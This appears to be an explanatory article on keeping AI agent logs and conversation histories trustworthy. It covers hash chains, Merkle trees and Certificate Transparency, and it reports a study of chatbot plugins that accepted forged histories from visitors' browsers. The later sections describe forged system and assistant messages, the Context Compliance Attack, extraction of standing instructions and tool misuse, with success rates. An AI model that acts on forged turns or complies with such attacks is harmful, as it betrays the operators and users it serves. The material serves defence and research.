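# Integrity of Logs and Interaction Histories in AI Agent Systems

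## What an agent's record is and what can go wrong with it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web search, a database or a payment service. Each run produces a record of messages, tool calls and results. The agent uses this record to decide what to do next, and engineers, auditors and courts may later use it to learn what the agent did. Both uses depend on the record being trustworthy. Research on the integrity of logs and interaction histories examines when these records can be trusted, how they go wrong, and how problems can be detected.

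### How an agent works

A language model keeps no memory between calls (OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless"), so anything it should know about earlier steps has to be sent to it again as text. A program called the harness sends this text, runs the model's tool calls and records what happened. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either produces a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

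A shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for a $40 refund, and the request becomes entry 1 in the agent's record. The harness sends the model the shop's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model replies with a request to look up the order (entry 2). The harness runs the lookup, and the shop's order system returns "not eligible" (entry 3). The harness calls the model again with the instructions, the tool list and all three entries, and the model writes a refusal (entry 4). If the customer replies an hour later, the next call contains all four entries plus the reply.

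The model's context is everything it reads at one step. The history is the part of the context that comes from earlier steps, including messages, tool results and saved memories. The record is the file or database that the harness saves about the run.

Each entry also carries a role, a label that names its supposed author: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the model and "tool" for what a tool returned. (Formats vary. OpenAI adds a "developer" role and sends tool results as a separate type of item.) Roles affect how much weight the model should give to a message, and Bolin lists them in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But the harness attaches these labels, and the provider largely takes them as given. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a page of its technical reference, says that assistant messages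 "are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says more explicitly that earlier turns need not come from its model Claude and that developers may supply "synthetic assistant messages". This feature is deliberate, but it means that the interface will generally accept invented turns as readily as real ones.

Providers now offer to store the history themselves. OpenAI has a service that keeps a conversation under a lasting identifier, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The model still depends on the history when the provider stores it, and OpenAI still bills the earlier messages as input on every call.

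A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step known as compaction. From then on, the full transcript differs from the text the model reads, even though nobody has tampered with either. An investigator who wants to know why the agent acted as it did after compaction needs both the full transcript and the shortened history.

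### One history, two uses

Often the record and the history are the same data. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user resumes a session in Claude Code, its coding agent, the program reloads the messages, tool calls and results from its saved transcript. Anthropic also states that these transcripts are stored on disk as plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Any program running with the user's permissions can therefore edit the history the agent will reload.

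The record's other use is as evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed confidential information. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can answer these questions with confidence in most deployed systems, in part because the records rarely have any protection against changes that go unnoticed.

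### Five properties of a sound record

"Trustworthy" can mean several things when people apply it to a record, and a record can have some of these properties without the others:

- Integrity: nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it.
- Authenticity: each entry really comes from the party it names.
- Completeness: the record leaves out nothing that happened.
- Freshness: the history is the current one, and not an old one that someone has presented again.
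- Truthfulness: events took place as the record describes them.

Truthfulness is the easiest property to confuse with the others. Suppose the agent had ended the conversation by writing "I have refunded your $40" without calling the payment service. The entry would be false because no refund was made, even though the entry would be unaltered and come from the model, and the history would be complete and current.

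### Four faults in the refund case

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names three ways a record can be wrong: omission (an entry is missing), rewrite (an entry's content has been changed) and fabrication (an entry describes something that never happened). Agents that reload old histories are open to a fourth, replay, in which a genuine entry or history reappears out of place. An attack, a software bug or a crash can cause any of these.

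The first problem is omission. If entry 3 is missing when the customer writes back to complain, the model reads a refusal with no reason behind it and may well give in to the complaint. An investigator reading the same record sees that the agent turned a customer down without an answer from the order system, and blames the model for a decision that the shop's rules dictated. Gaps are hard to spot because a missing entry can look exactly like an event that never happened. In a variation on their email case, Nian and colleagues imagine that the agent first tried to send a different message, was stopped by a policy check, reworded the text and got human approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage does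 not by itself distinguish a step that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

Who a rewrite harms depends on when it happens. If someone changes "not eligible" to "eligible" before the second call, the model reads the false answer and pays out $40. The record then looks consistent, since the tool approved the refund and the agent paid it, so the investigator suspects the order system. If someone makes the same change after the run, the agent has behaved correctly and no money has moved, but the investigator sees an agent that refused a customer who was entitled to a refund.

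A fabricated entry might be a fifth message, in the assistant role, promising the $40 as a gesture of goodwill. On the next call, the model receives this promise as its own earlier statement and may act on it. Later, the investigator finds the offer attributed to the agent and records an error by the model, which never wrote the message. The shop has to dispute an offer that appears in its own files.

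Replay is less intuitive because every entry involved is real. Suppose the same customer returned a different item last month, and the order system responded "eligible". If that entry were presented again in place of today's response, it would lead the agent to pay, and an investigator who checked it against the order system's output would find that the system did produce it. Whole histories can also be replayed. Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state from which it can restart after a crash. Suppose the shop overrules the refusal, the agent pays the $40, and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The history the model reads then has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again.

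*ACRFence* (2026) tested this kind of failure with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, against simulated outside services, including a bank that recognized duplicate transfers by a unique identifier. A restored agent composes its request again and may word it differently, so the receiving service can treat it as a new order. Duplicate actions occurred in all 10 trials with a checkpoint restore and in none of the 10 without one. The trials were few and the services simulated, but the difference suggests that the restore mechanism was the cause. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of the same outcome for payments and for permissions that someone has since revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll an agent back, so there has been little study of the effects of rollback.

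Rollback creates a subtler problem for investigators when it replaces one valid result with another. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that releases software if it passes a test drawn at random from a larger set. The first test catches a defect. After a rollback, the agent draws again, misses the defect and releases the software. Both test results are valid, so someone who examined either one alone would not see that the fault was replacing the first with the second.

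### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools underlie most proposals for protecting records. A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string, called its digest. Changing a single character produces an entirely different digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. If the shop stores the digest of entry 3 in a safe place, it can later confirm that the entry still reads "not eligible". The digest needs a safe place because computing one requires no secret, so an intruder who can reach both the entry and its digest can replace both. Hash chains and Merkle trees tie many digests together, which reduces the amount that has to be kept safe.

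A message authentication code adds a secret key to the calculation. Only someone who holds the key can produce the right code for a given text or check it. If the order system and the harness share a key, the harness can verify that "not eligible" came from the order system and that nobody altered it on the way. But the code is of little use in a dispute between the two, because either could have produced it.

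A digital signature removes this limitation by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for creating signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use only to check them. An outside auditor can then confirm that the holder of the order system's private key signed this exact answer. Nian and colleagues therefore place signed records at the top of their four-level scale of integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected records. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

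None of these tools establishes on its own that a text is current. The reasoning that models produce before they answer provides a good illustration. Providers send it to the harness in encrypted form, and the harness returns it with the next call. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, a 2026 blog post, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces rejected any reasoning block he had altered, but accepted unaltered old blocks in other sessions and even in other accounts. In one test, a session had reasoned about a social security number; when Green replayed the block in a new session under a different account, the model produced the number without prompting. Most replays had no visible effect. The blocks were authentic, in other words, but not fresh. (Anthropic's blocks include a field named "signature", which, as far as Green could determine, is not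 one.)

Anthropic has since changed the interface to check that each of these blocks comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, as its *Preserved thinking* describes. The check covers all accounts on the newest models, but only recently created accounts on several others. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. It offers only partial protection against a forged history. A developer can choose to have mismatched blocks dropped, in which case the request goes through with the edited messages. The check also cannot catch a tool result that was false when the harness first sent it.

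Older logging standards use numbering to address freshness and completeness. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies a way to protect syslog, a common format for system logs. The signer periodically sends a signed block that lists the hashes of earlier messages in numbered order, along with a session number that should increase at every restart. A reviewer can then identify missing, out-of-order or duplicate messages. If the refund agent's entries had been protected this way, removing entry 3 would have left a signed hash with no matching message.

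This works only for entries that reached the signer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that if the party under audit never logs a forbidden action, its signed entries are the same as if the action had not occurred, and every check still succeeds. Showing that an agent broke no rule therefore requires independent records in which a violation would have appeared, whereas one authenticated entry, together with a full list of what the agent had permission to do, can be enough to show that it broke one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists completeness as a non-goal of its logging system.

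How far a signed record can be trusted also depends on who holds the key. Kelsey and colleagues note that whoever controls a private key "can sign anything it pleases", and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not guarantee the truth of entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine. This matters for agents because in all sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, the harness is the only writer of its own record. If such a harness writes "eligible" when the order system returns "not eligible", and then signs the entry, the signature on the false entry will still verify.

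## Tamper-evident logs, from hash chains to Certificate Transparency

A digest or signature on a single log entry protects only that entry, so an investigator cannot use it to tell whether entries before or after it were removed. Protecting the whole record requires linking its entries together. Cryptographers developed most of the techniques for this long before AI agents existed, and agent logs now reuse them with few changes. For example, *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) builds an agent log from a hash chain and the tree structure of Certificate Transparency, a public system for auditing website certificates.

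### Linking entries together

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how anyone could prove when a digital document was created. Numbered, sewn-in pages make a late insertion in a lab notebook obvious, but digital files have no equivalent. A client could send a document's hash to a time-stamping service, which would add the date and sign the result. However, the service could still collude with a client and sign a false date.

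Haber and Stornetta's solution makes each certificate depend on the one before it. A certificate contains the client's hash, a sequence number, the time and data from the previous certificate. The service cannot back-date a document, because other clients already hold the certificates from the earlier period, which do not refer to it. It cannot post-date one either, because it would need hashes from requests it has not yet received. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client in line to produce theirs, then the client after that, and so on. They acknowledged one remaining attack: preparing a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

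A hash chain applies the same idea within a single log. The digest for each entry covers both the entry and the previous digest. In the refund record, with H as the hash function and D0 as a fixed starting value, the chain looks like this:

```
D1 = H(D0, "customer asks for a $40 refund")
D2 = H(D1, "look up the order")
D3 = H(D2, "not eligible")
D4 = H(D3, "refund refused")
```

Suppose an intruder changes entry 3 to "eligible" and leaves everything else alone. A reviewer who recomputes the chain gets the stored D1 and D2, but H(D2, "eligible") does not match the stored D3, so the check fails at entry 3. If the intruder also replaces D3, the check fails at entry 4 instead, because hashing the new D3 with the refusal does not give the stored D4. If the intruder replaces D4 too, every check within the file succeeds, and only a copy of the original D4 kept out of the intruder's reach will reveal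 the change. Someone therefore needs to keep only one short value safe, however long the log is.

### Keeping the last digest elsewhere

Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could hash each day's documents into a log and have only the log time-stamped. This works because nobody knows at the time which few documents will later prove incriminating. Similarly, a shop that handles hundreds of refunds a day has little reason to falsify any particular conversation until a dispute begins, and by then the log's digest is already outside the shop's control.

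Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed printing summary digests in newspapers, which libraries in many places keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used the linking scheme since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash circled in *The New York Times*. Depositing a digest outside the owner's control in this way is now called anchoring.

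The logging system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built for agents anchors its digests on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anchoring 100,000 events cost $2.30 when the system posted one digest for every 100 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and see a case for a public blockchain mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. Whatever the medium, the log's owner can still rewrite entries added since the last anchor. The blockchain also holds only the digests, so somebody still has to keep the entries and hand them over when asked.

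### Erasing keys after each entry

Schneier and Kelsey designed a secure log for a machine that an attacker might eventually take over, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to its bank. They described it in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and in a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

The machine starts with a secret key shared with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a message authentication code over the new chain value. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds key 5 but cannot compute key 3. The intruder can change entry 3 and recompute D3 and D4, but cannot produce the matching codes. The trusted machine still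 has key 1, so it can derive every later key and will find that the codes don't match. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity and describe logs that have it as forward-secure.

Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, since the intruder holds the current key. Cryptography cannot prevent deletion either. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing it requires write-once hardware, such as the printer Cliff Stoll once attached to a networked computer for this purpose.

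They also point out that their scheme is only interesting when the machine has no fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, because otherwise it could send each entry there as it was written. An agent's harness usually calls a remote model at every step, so for many agents it may be simpler to copy the entries to someone else's machine. Key erasure is also weak protection against an operator who expects to rewrite the records, because the operator can secretly keep the old keys.

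### What a chain misses

The last entries in a log are the easiest to remove. Deleting entry 4 and D4 leaves a valid chain of three entries, with no reference to a fourth. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and show that Schneier and Kelsey's log is vulnerable to it, because the trusted machine has no record of how many entries to expect. Intruders have a motive to do this, since the most recent entries are likely to show how they got in. Schneier and Kelsey require a special closing entry, which an intruder cannot forge at an earlier point in the log. But a log that is still open has no closing entry yet, and an agent that crashes may never write one.

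Ma and Tsudik propose folding the codes for all entries into a single running code and erasing the individual ones. An intruder who deletes entries from the end of the log cannot subtract their contribution from the running code, so the shortened log fails the check. However, a reviewer who wants to check one entry has to verify all of them. Arslan instead lets someone who exports part of the Janus log include a signed manifest. An auditor can require the manifest or compare the log with a latest digest obtained elsewhere. Without either, the auditor cannot tell a truncated log from a complete but shorter one.

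A log's owner can do more than an intruder because the owner has the signing key. The shop could change entry 3, recompute D3 and D4, and sign the result. Arslan lists this among the attacks that Janus does not stop, since its signatures prove who wrote a log but not that the writer produced only one. Anchoring would help if the shop had deposited D4 before it had a reason to lie, but Janus's anchoring has been designed but not built.

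An owner can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different readers, which is called equivocation. Suppose the shop's supplier reimburses it for refunds. The shop could show the customer the log in which the order system answered "not eligible", and show the supplier another in which the item was eligible and the shop paid out $40. Both logs would have valid chains and signatures, so neither reader could detect the equivocation alone. They would have to compare their latest digests. If one had read the log earlier than the other, the digests would differ even if the shop were honest, and they would need every entry in between to check whether the later log continued the earlier one.

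### Trees and short proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made these comparisons cheap. They assume that the party keeping the log is completely untrusted and that outside auditors will keep demanding proof of its good behaviour. Their log is a version of the Merkle tree, in which digests are hashed together in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For the refund record, the tree has four leaves:

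```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1    h2   h3    h4
```

Here h1 to h4 are the digests of the four entries, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4, and the root is the hash of h12 and h34. The shop signs the root and publishes it. (Certificate Transparency puts different prefixes on leaves and on higher nodes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off one kind as the other.)

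An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the customer has the text of entry 3 and the published root. The shop sends her two digests, h4 and h12. She hashes "not eligible" to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If her result matches the published root, entry 3 in the log is "not eligible". If the entry were "eligible" instead, the shop could not feasibly find any pair of digests that would lead her to the published root. She doesn't need to see the other three entries. Doubling the length of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20.

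A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose an auditor noted the root when the log had only three entries. Under Certificate Transparency's rule for incomplete trees, that root was H(h12, h3). The shop has since added entry 4 and published a new root, and it sends the auditor h3, h4 and h12. The auditor makes two calculations:

- H(h12, h3) must equal the old root.
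- H(h12, H(h3, h4)) must equal the new root.

If the shop changed entry 3 in the meantime, the old root was computed from the original h3 and the new root from a different one, so no single value can pass both tests. Anyone who has already seen the four-entry root can detect truncation with the same kind of proof, because the shop cannot show that any later version of a shortened log extends the four-entry log.

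In a tree-based log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach could prove that a randomly chosen event was present using about 3 kilobytes of data. The same proof in a plain hash chain would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, because an auditor cannot skip entries. Proof size grows with the logarithm of the number of entries in a tree, but in direct proportion to the number of intervening entries in a chain.

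Hash chains are somewhat faster to write to, but Crosby and Wallach consider this advantage short-lived. A fair comparison must include the work of auditing, because if the party keeping a log knows that nobody will ever audit a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root without being caught. Auditors who check only a random selection of roots are still very likely to catch someone who tampers regularly.

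The tree can also prove that the answer to a query is complete. Suppose each node records the largest refund beneath it. When an auditor asks for all refunds above $100, the shop can leave out any branch whose maximum is $100 or less, and the auditor can verify from those maximums that the branches contain nothing relevant. This prevents the shop from hiding a refund that is in the log, but it doesn't detect a refund that the harness never logged.

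### Certificate Transparency and the need to compare notes

Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and one issued to the wrong person could let an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible by recording certificates in public logs. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates without evidence of logging, so most of the web now depends on these logs.

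*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes how the logs work. Anyone can submit a certificate. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise to include the certificate, and periodically publishes a signed tree head, which gives the number of entries in the tree and its root hash. If the log later cannot supply an inclusion proof for a certificate it accepted, the signed timestamp is evidence against it. Monitors regularly fetch all new entries and look for unexpected certificates for the websites they are responsible for. The log doesn't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate, so it relies on giving someone who would recognize the certificate as bad a chance to see it.

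Outside monitoring may be the hardest part of Certificate Transparency to reproduce for agents. A bank can spot a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but few outsiders could recognize a false entry in a shop's refund log, and custom
 privacy would usually prevent outsiders from reading the log. There is still interest in similar outside services for agents, including in Verifiable Agent Conversation Records, a format proposed at the IETF, an internet standards body.

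Public logs can also equivocate, showing different things to different people. In an earlier draft of the specification, Laurie argued that Merkle trees remove the need to trust logs blindly, because comparing roots would expose equivocation. In the published version, Laurie and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a log with inconsistent views can get around the auditing they describe, so each log has to be treated as a trusted third party. They leave methods for comparing views to other work.

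If two observers hold signed tree heads for the same number of entries and the roots differ, they have proof of misconduct that anyone can check. If the numbers of entries differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which a log with two branches cannot provide. The harder part is getting observers to exchange tree heads. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients forward every signed root to auditors as soon as they receive it, or that the log's owner publish each root where everyone will see the same one. Both approaches need at least one honest auditor to do the checking.

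### When each party keeps its own log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) has every computer in a network keep its own hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, whereas in the designs so far one party writes the log and others check it. With each message, the sender includes its signature on the latest value in its own hash chain. The recipient replies with a signed acknowledgement that covers its own log, so each side has evidence of what the other has recorded.

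If the shop's harness and its order system worked this way, the order system would log its answer, "not eligible", and sign a chain value that covered it. The harness would have to include that signature in its own entry for the answer. If the harness later changed the entry to "eligible", it would need a matching signature from the order system, which it could not forge. The order system would also hold the harness's signed acknowledgement of the original answer. An investigator could therefore tell which of the two had altered its log, unless they were working together.

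PeerReview assigns each computer a set of witnesses, other computers that collect its signed chain values and periodically request the log entries that connect them. A computer with two versions of its log cannot produce a single chain that fits all the values it has signed. The witnesses also feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the software and check that it produces the logged outputs. Each computer or at least one of its witnesses must follow the protocol. With full checking, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the system to a few hundred computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows it to grow much larger.

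Replay only works for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. Arslan adapts the idea by replaying only the fixed rules that approve or refuse an agent's action, and taking the model's proposals from the log.

| Design | What it can prove | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps (Haber and Stornetta) | A document existed at the stated time, between its neighbours in the sequence | Other clients to keep their certificates, or a newspaper archive |
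| Hash chain with an outside anchor | Nobody has changed the entries up to the anchored digest | Whoever holds the anchor |
| Forward-secure log (Schneier and Kelsey) | Nobody has altered the entries made before a break-in | The logging machine to have erased its old keys, and the machine that holds the first key |
| Tree-based log (Crosby and Wallach) | An entry is in the log, and the new log extends the old one | At least one honest auditor who sees the published roots |
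| Certificate Transparency (Laurie and colleagues) | A certificate is in a public log | The log, unless observers compare tree heads, and monitors to spot bad certificates |
| PeerReview (Haeberlen and colleagues) | What each party sent and received, and whether it followed its software | At least one honest witness for each dishonest party, and the reference software |

All of these designs preserve an entry whether it is true or false. If a harness writes "eligible" in place of "not eligible", a chain or a tree will not detect the change, and neither will a signature. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment with a sealed log that held false entries. PeerReview would expose the harness's false entry if the order system kept its own log, but it would not expose a wrong answer from the order system itself. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station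 that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Catching that error would require another source of information, such as nearby stations or a satellite image.

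## Website chatbots that trusted the visitor's copy of the conversation

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a record after it is written, but many website chatbots introduce a flaw earlier by leaving the conversation history in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message. A visitor who edits that copy changes what the model reads. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues found this flaw in eight chatbot products used by about 8,000 websites (*When AI Meets the Web*, 2025, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy).

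### Seventeen plugins on 10,417 websites

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their website by installing a plugin that passes visitors' messages to a commercial language model and displays the replies. Kaya and colleagues selected 17 such plugins. Seven were made for WordPress, the most common software for building websites, and ten work on any site. The researchers searched the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 sites, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. Only 125 of 200 sites that the researchers checked by hand had a chatbot that answered, so fewer than 8,000 sites were probably open to attack at any one time.

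The researchers then installed each plugin on their own test site and watched the traffic between browser and server to see where the conversation was kept between messages. Three plugins held a connection open for the whole conversation, which preserved the history. The other 14 sent each message as a separate web request. Six of those stored the history on a server, and the remaining eight had the browser send back some or all of it with each message. None of these eight checked whether the returned history matched the real conversation.

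If the refund shop used one of these eight plugins, the customer's browser would send back all four entries along with her next message. Before the request left her computer, she could add a fifth entry, in the assistant role, promising her the $40. All eight plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages.

### Why a false role label works

Providers train their models to give some roles more authority than others, a defence known as the instruction hierarchy. The operator's system message ranks above user messages, and tool output ranks lowest. If a customer types that the shop's refund rules no longer apply, a well-trained model will therefore usually ignore the claim.

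A forged system message puts the same words under a label that the model has learned to obey, and the model cannot check who attached the label. Kaya and colleagues point out that the forgery also differs from the examples the model learned to refuse in training, where the hostile instruction was in a low-ranking role. They note that changing that role can take as little as one token, the small unit of text that models read.

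A likely reason forged assistant messages work is that models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already. The assistant role's priority doesn't explain it. In the order Bolin gives for OpenAI's models, that role comes below the user role, so a forged assistant message should carry less weight than a typed request.

Research on chat history tampering in 2024 showed that a user could type text laid out like earlier turns into an ordinary message, and chat models would take it for genuine history. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, March 2025) described the Context Compliance Attack, which needs no such disguise because the attacker edits the history directly. The attacker inserts an assistant turn in which the model seems to have offered forbidden material, and then accepts the offer. The two Microsoft researchers tried this on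 18 models with 11 tasks, ranging from a profane rant to bomb-making instructions. Only the two Llama 2 models resisted every task.

Russinovich and Salem counted a task as a success if any of five attempts worked, and they did not report how often the models complied without a forged turn. Their results show that the attack can work, but not how much of the success came from the forgery. Kaya and colleagues did compare compliance with and without forged turns.

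### What forging the history added

In the first test, Kaya and colleagues picked 300 live websites that used the most common plugin and tried to get each chatbot to reveal its standing instructions. They put their contact details in every request and offered the sites ways to opt out. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one of the methods worked on 219 sites, or 73%. The forged messages also had more persuasive wording than the plain request, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the role label.

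A controlled experiment separated the two. The researchers built a simulated sales chatbot for a company that makes water bottles and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They placed the same hostile instructions in the visitor's own message, in a forged assistant message or in a forged system message, and made ten attempts with each combination. There were three attacks:

- revealing the chatbot's standing instructions
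- writing computer code, which an outsider could exploit to get free use of a model the shop pays for
- misusing a tool that notifies staff, so that it posted the attacker's link in a channel the whole company could read

They also varied the standing instructions, which they based on examples extracted from live sites. The loose version set few limits. The hardened version told the chatbot to refuse anything outside its role, and the strictest version added an explicit ban on coding. The table gives average success rates for the second and third attacks. Only OpenAI's interface accepted additional system messages at the time, so the last column covers five models and the others cover all 11.

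| Attack | Standing instructions | Visitor's own message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Writing code | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Writing code | Hardened, coding banned | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misusing the tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misusing the tool | Hardened | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misusing the tool | Hardened, coding banned | 37% | 71% | 60% |

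Kaya and colleagues report that forging increases success three- to eightfold. For unauthorized tasks such as coding, they give success rates of 25 to 100% when a plugin lets visitors forge roles and 0 to 25% when it keeps the roles apart. The averages in the table fall slightly outside the 25 to 100% range, but the gap is large in every coding row.

Stricter instructions helped a great deal against the coding attack. No visitor who stayed in the user role got any code, although forged messages still often succeeded. The same instructions did not protect the notification tool, and visitors who forged messages misused it more often when the instructions were stricter. Kaya and colleagues conclude that a tool's instructions need to be hardened separately. When they had a language model rewrite those instructions to resist hijacking, attacks succeeded 40 to 75% less often.

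Forging a message did not always make an attack more successful. Google's models misused the tool in every attempt made from the visitor's own message, so forging a role could not raise the rate. They also revealed loose standing instructions more often to an ordinary visitor (83%) than to one who forged an assistant message (60%). All 11 models have since been superseded, and the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current ones. Other researchers have directly tested whether models can notice forged turns in their own history.

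In the experiment, Anthropic's and Google's interfaces returned an error when a plugin forwarded an extra system message. Anthropic now accepts system messages partway through a conversation on some models, so that error no longer reliably protects a plugin that forwards whatever the browser sends.

### Forged histories and tools

When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text. The most common plugin added tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools written by the site's own developers for tasks such as tracking orders. The researchers did not attack these custom tools, because doing so could have caused real harm, but they expect them to be at least as vulnerable as the standard ones.

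Forging becomes more direct when the history can contain tool calls. Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, warns developers that a forged tool result can mislead the model about what a tool returned, such as a false "eligible" from the order system in the refund case. In the framework's Python version, if the last message in the history is a tool call, the harness runs it immediately without calling the model. Someone who could write the end of the refund agent's history could therefore choose both the payment and the amount. Training the model would not prevent this, because the request would never reach it. The framework advises developers to build the history only from the application's own data.

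### What the site owners could see

None of the eight plugins' dashboards, where site owners read past conversations, showed any sign of the forgeries. They left out all system messages, real and forged, and displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had replaced it in the request. A shop owner looking into the chatbot's strange promise would see an ordinary greeting, the customer's question and an answer that made no sense, and would naturally conclude that the model had made a mistake.

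The record did not match the history, and the owner could read only the record. For three of the plugins, however, the forged messages appeared in the model provider's logs, because the provider had recorded the request it received. The owner could open these logs with the shop's own account. The owner had no such log for the other five plugins.

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most common plugin, used on about half of the 8,000 sites, had moved message handling to its servers and introduced stricter default instructions. The maker of the second most common plugin acknowledged the problem but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The other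 makers did not respond or had not fixed the flaw when the study appeared.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two years, even though the two most popular WordPress chatbot plugins each had more than ten published reports of ordinary web vulnerabilities.

### Two ways to repair the refund chatbot

The simplest repair is to keep the history on the server. The browser sends only the customer's new message and an identifier for the conversation. The server loads the four stored entries, adds the new message as entry 5, labels it "user" and calls the model. The customer can still type anything, but she cannot choose a role or change an earlier entry. According to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a blog post about the Context Compliance Attack, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were not susceptible because they already kept the history on the server. The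 identifier has to be hard to guess, and the server should check that it belongs to the customer who sends it, or one customer could continue another's conversation.

A shop can also leave storage to the model provider. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes using a stored conversation or continuing from the identifier of an earlier response. OpenAI deletes responses after 30 days by default, unless they are attached to a stored conversation. A shop that expects disputes would need to use stored conversations or keep its own copy.

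The second repair leaves the history with the browser but adds a message authentication code. Russinovich and Salem suggest signing histories because storing every conversation for every user can be expensive, and Kaya and colleagues suggest signing the individual messages. The shop both creates and checks the code, so it needs only one secret key, which never leaves its server. After entry 4, the server computes the following and sends it to the browser with the history:

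```
code = MAC(key, entries 1 to 4 with their roles)
```

When the customer replies, her browser returns the four entries and the code. The server recomputes the code from those entries. If she has changed "not eligible" to "eligible", or added a promise in the assistant role, the two codes differ and the server rejects the request.

The code should cover the whole list of messages in order. If each message had only its own code, the customer could delete a message or insert one from another conversation, and every remaining code would still be correct.

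Neither repair works for a model that people run on their own computers, because they control everything it reads. Russinovich and Salem suggest that such a model would have to be redesigned to reject histories without a valid signature. But a user who controls the software could presumably remove that check.

### When the old history is genuine

An authentication code does not prevent replay attacks. Neither Russinovich and Salem nor Kaya and colleagues discuss this problem, but it matters once a chatbot can spend money.

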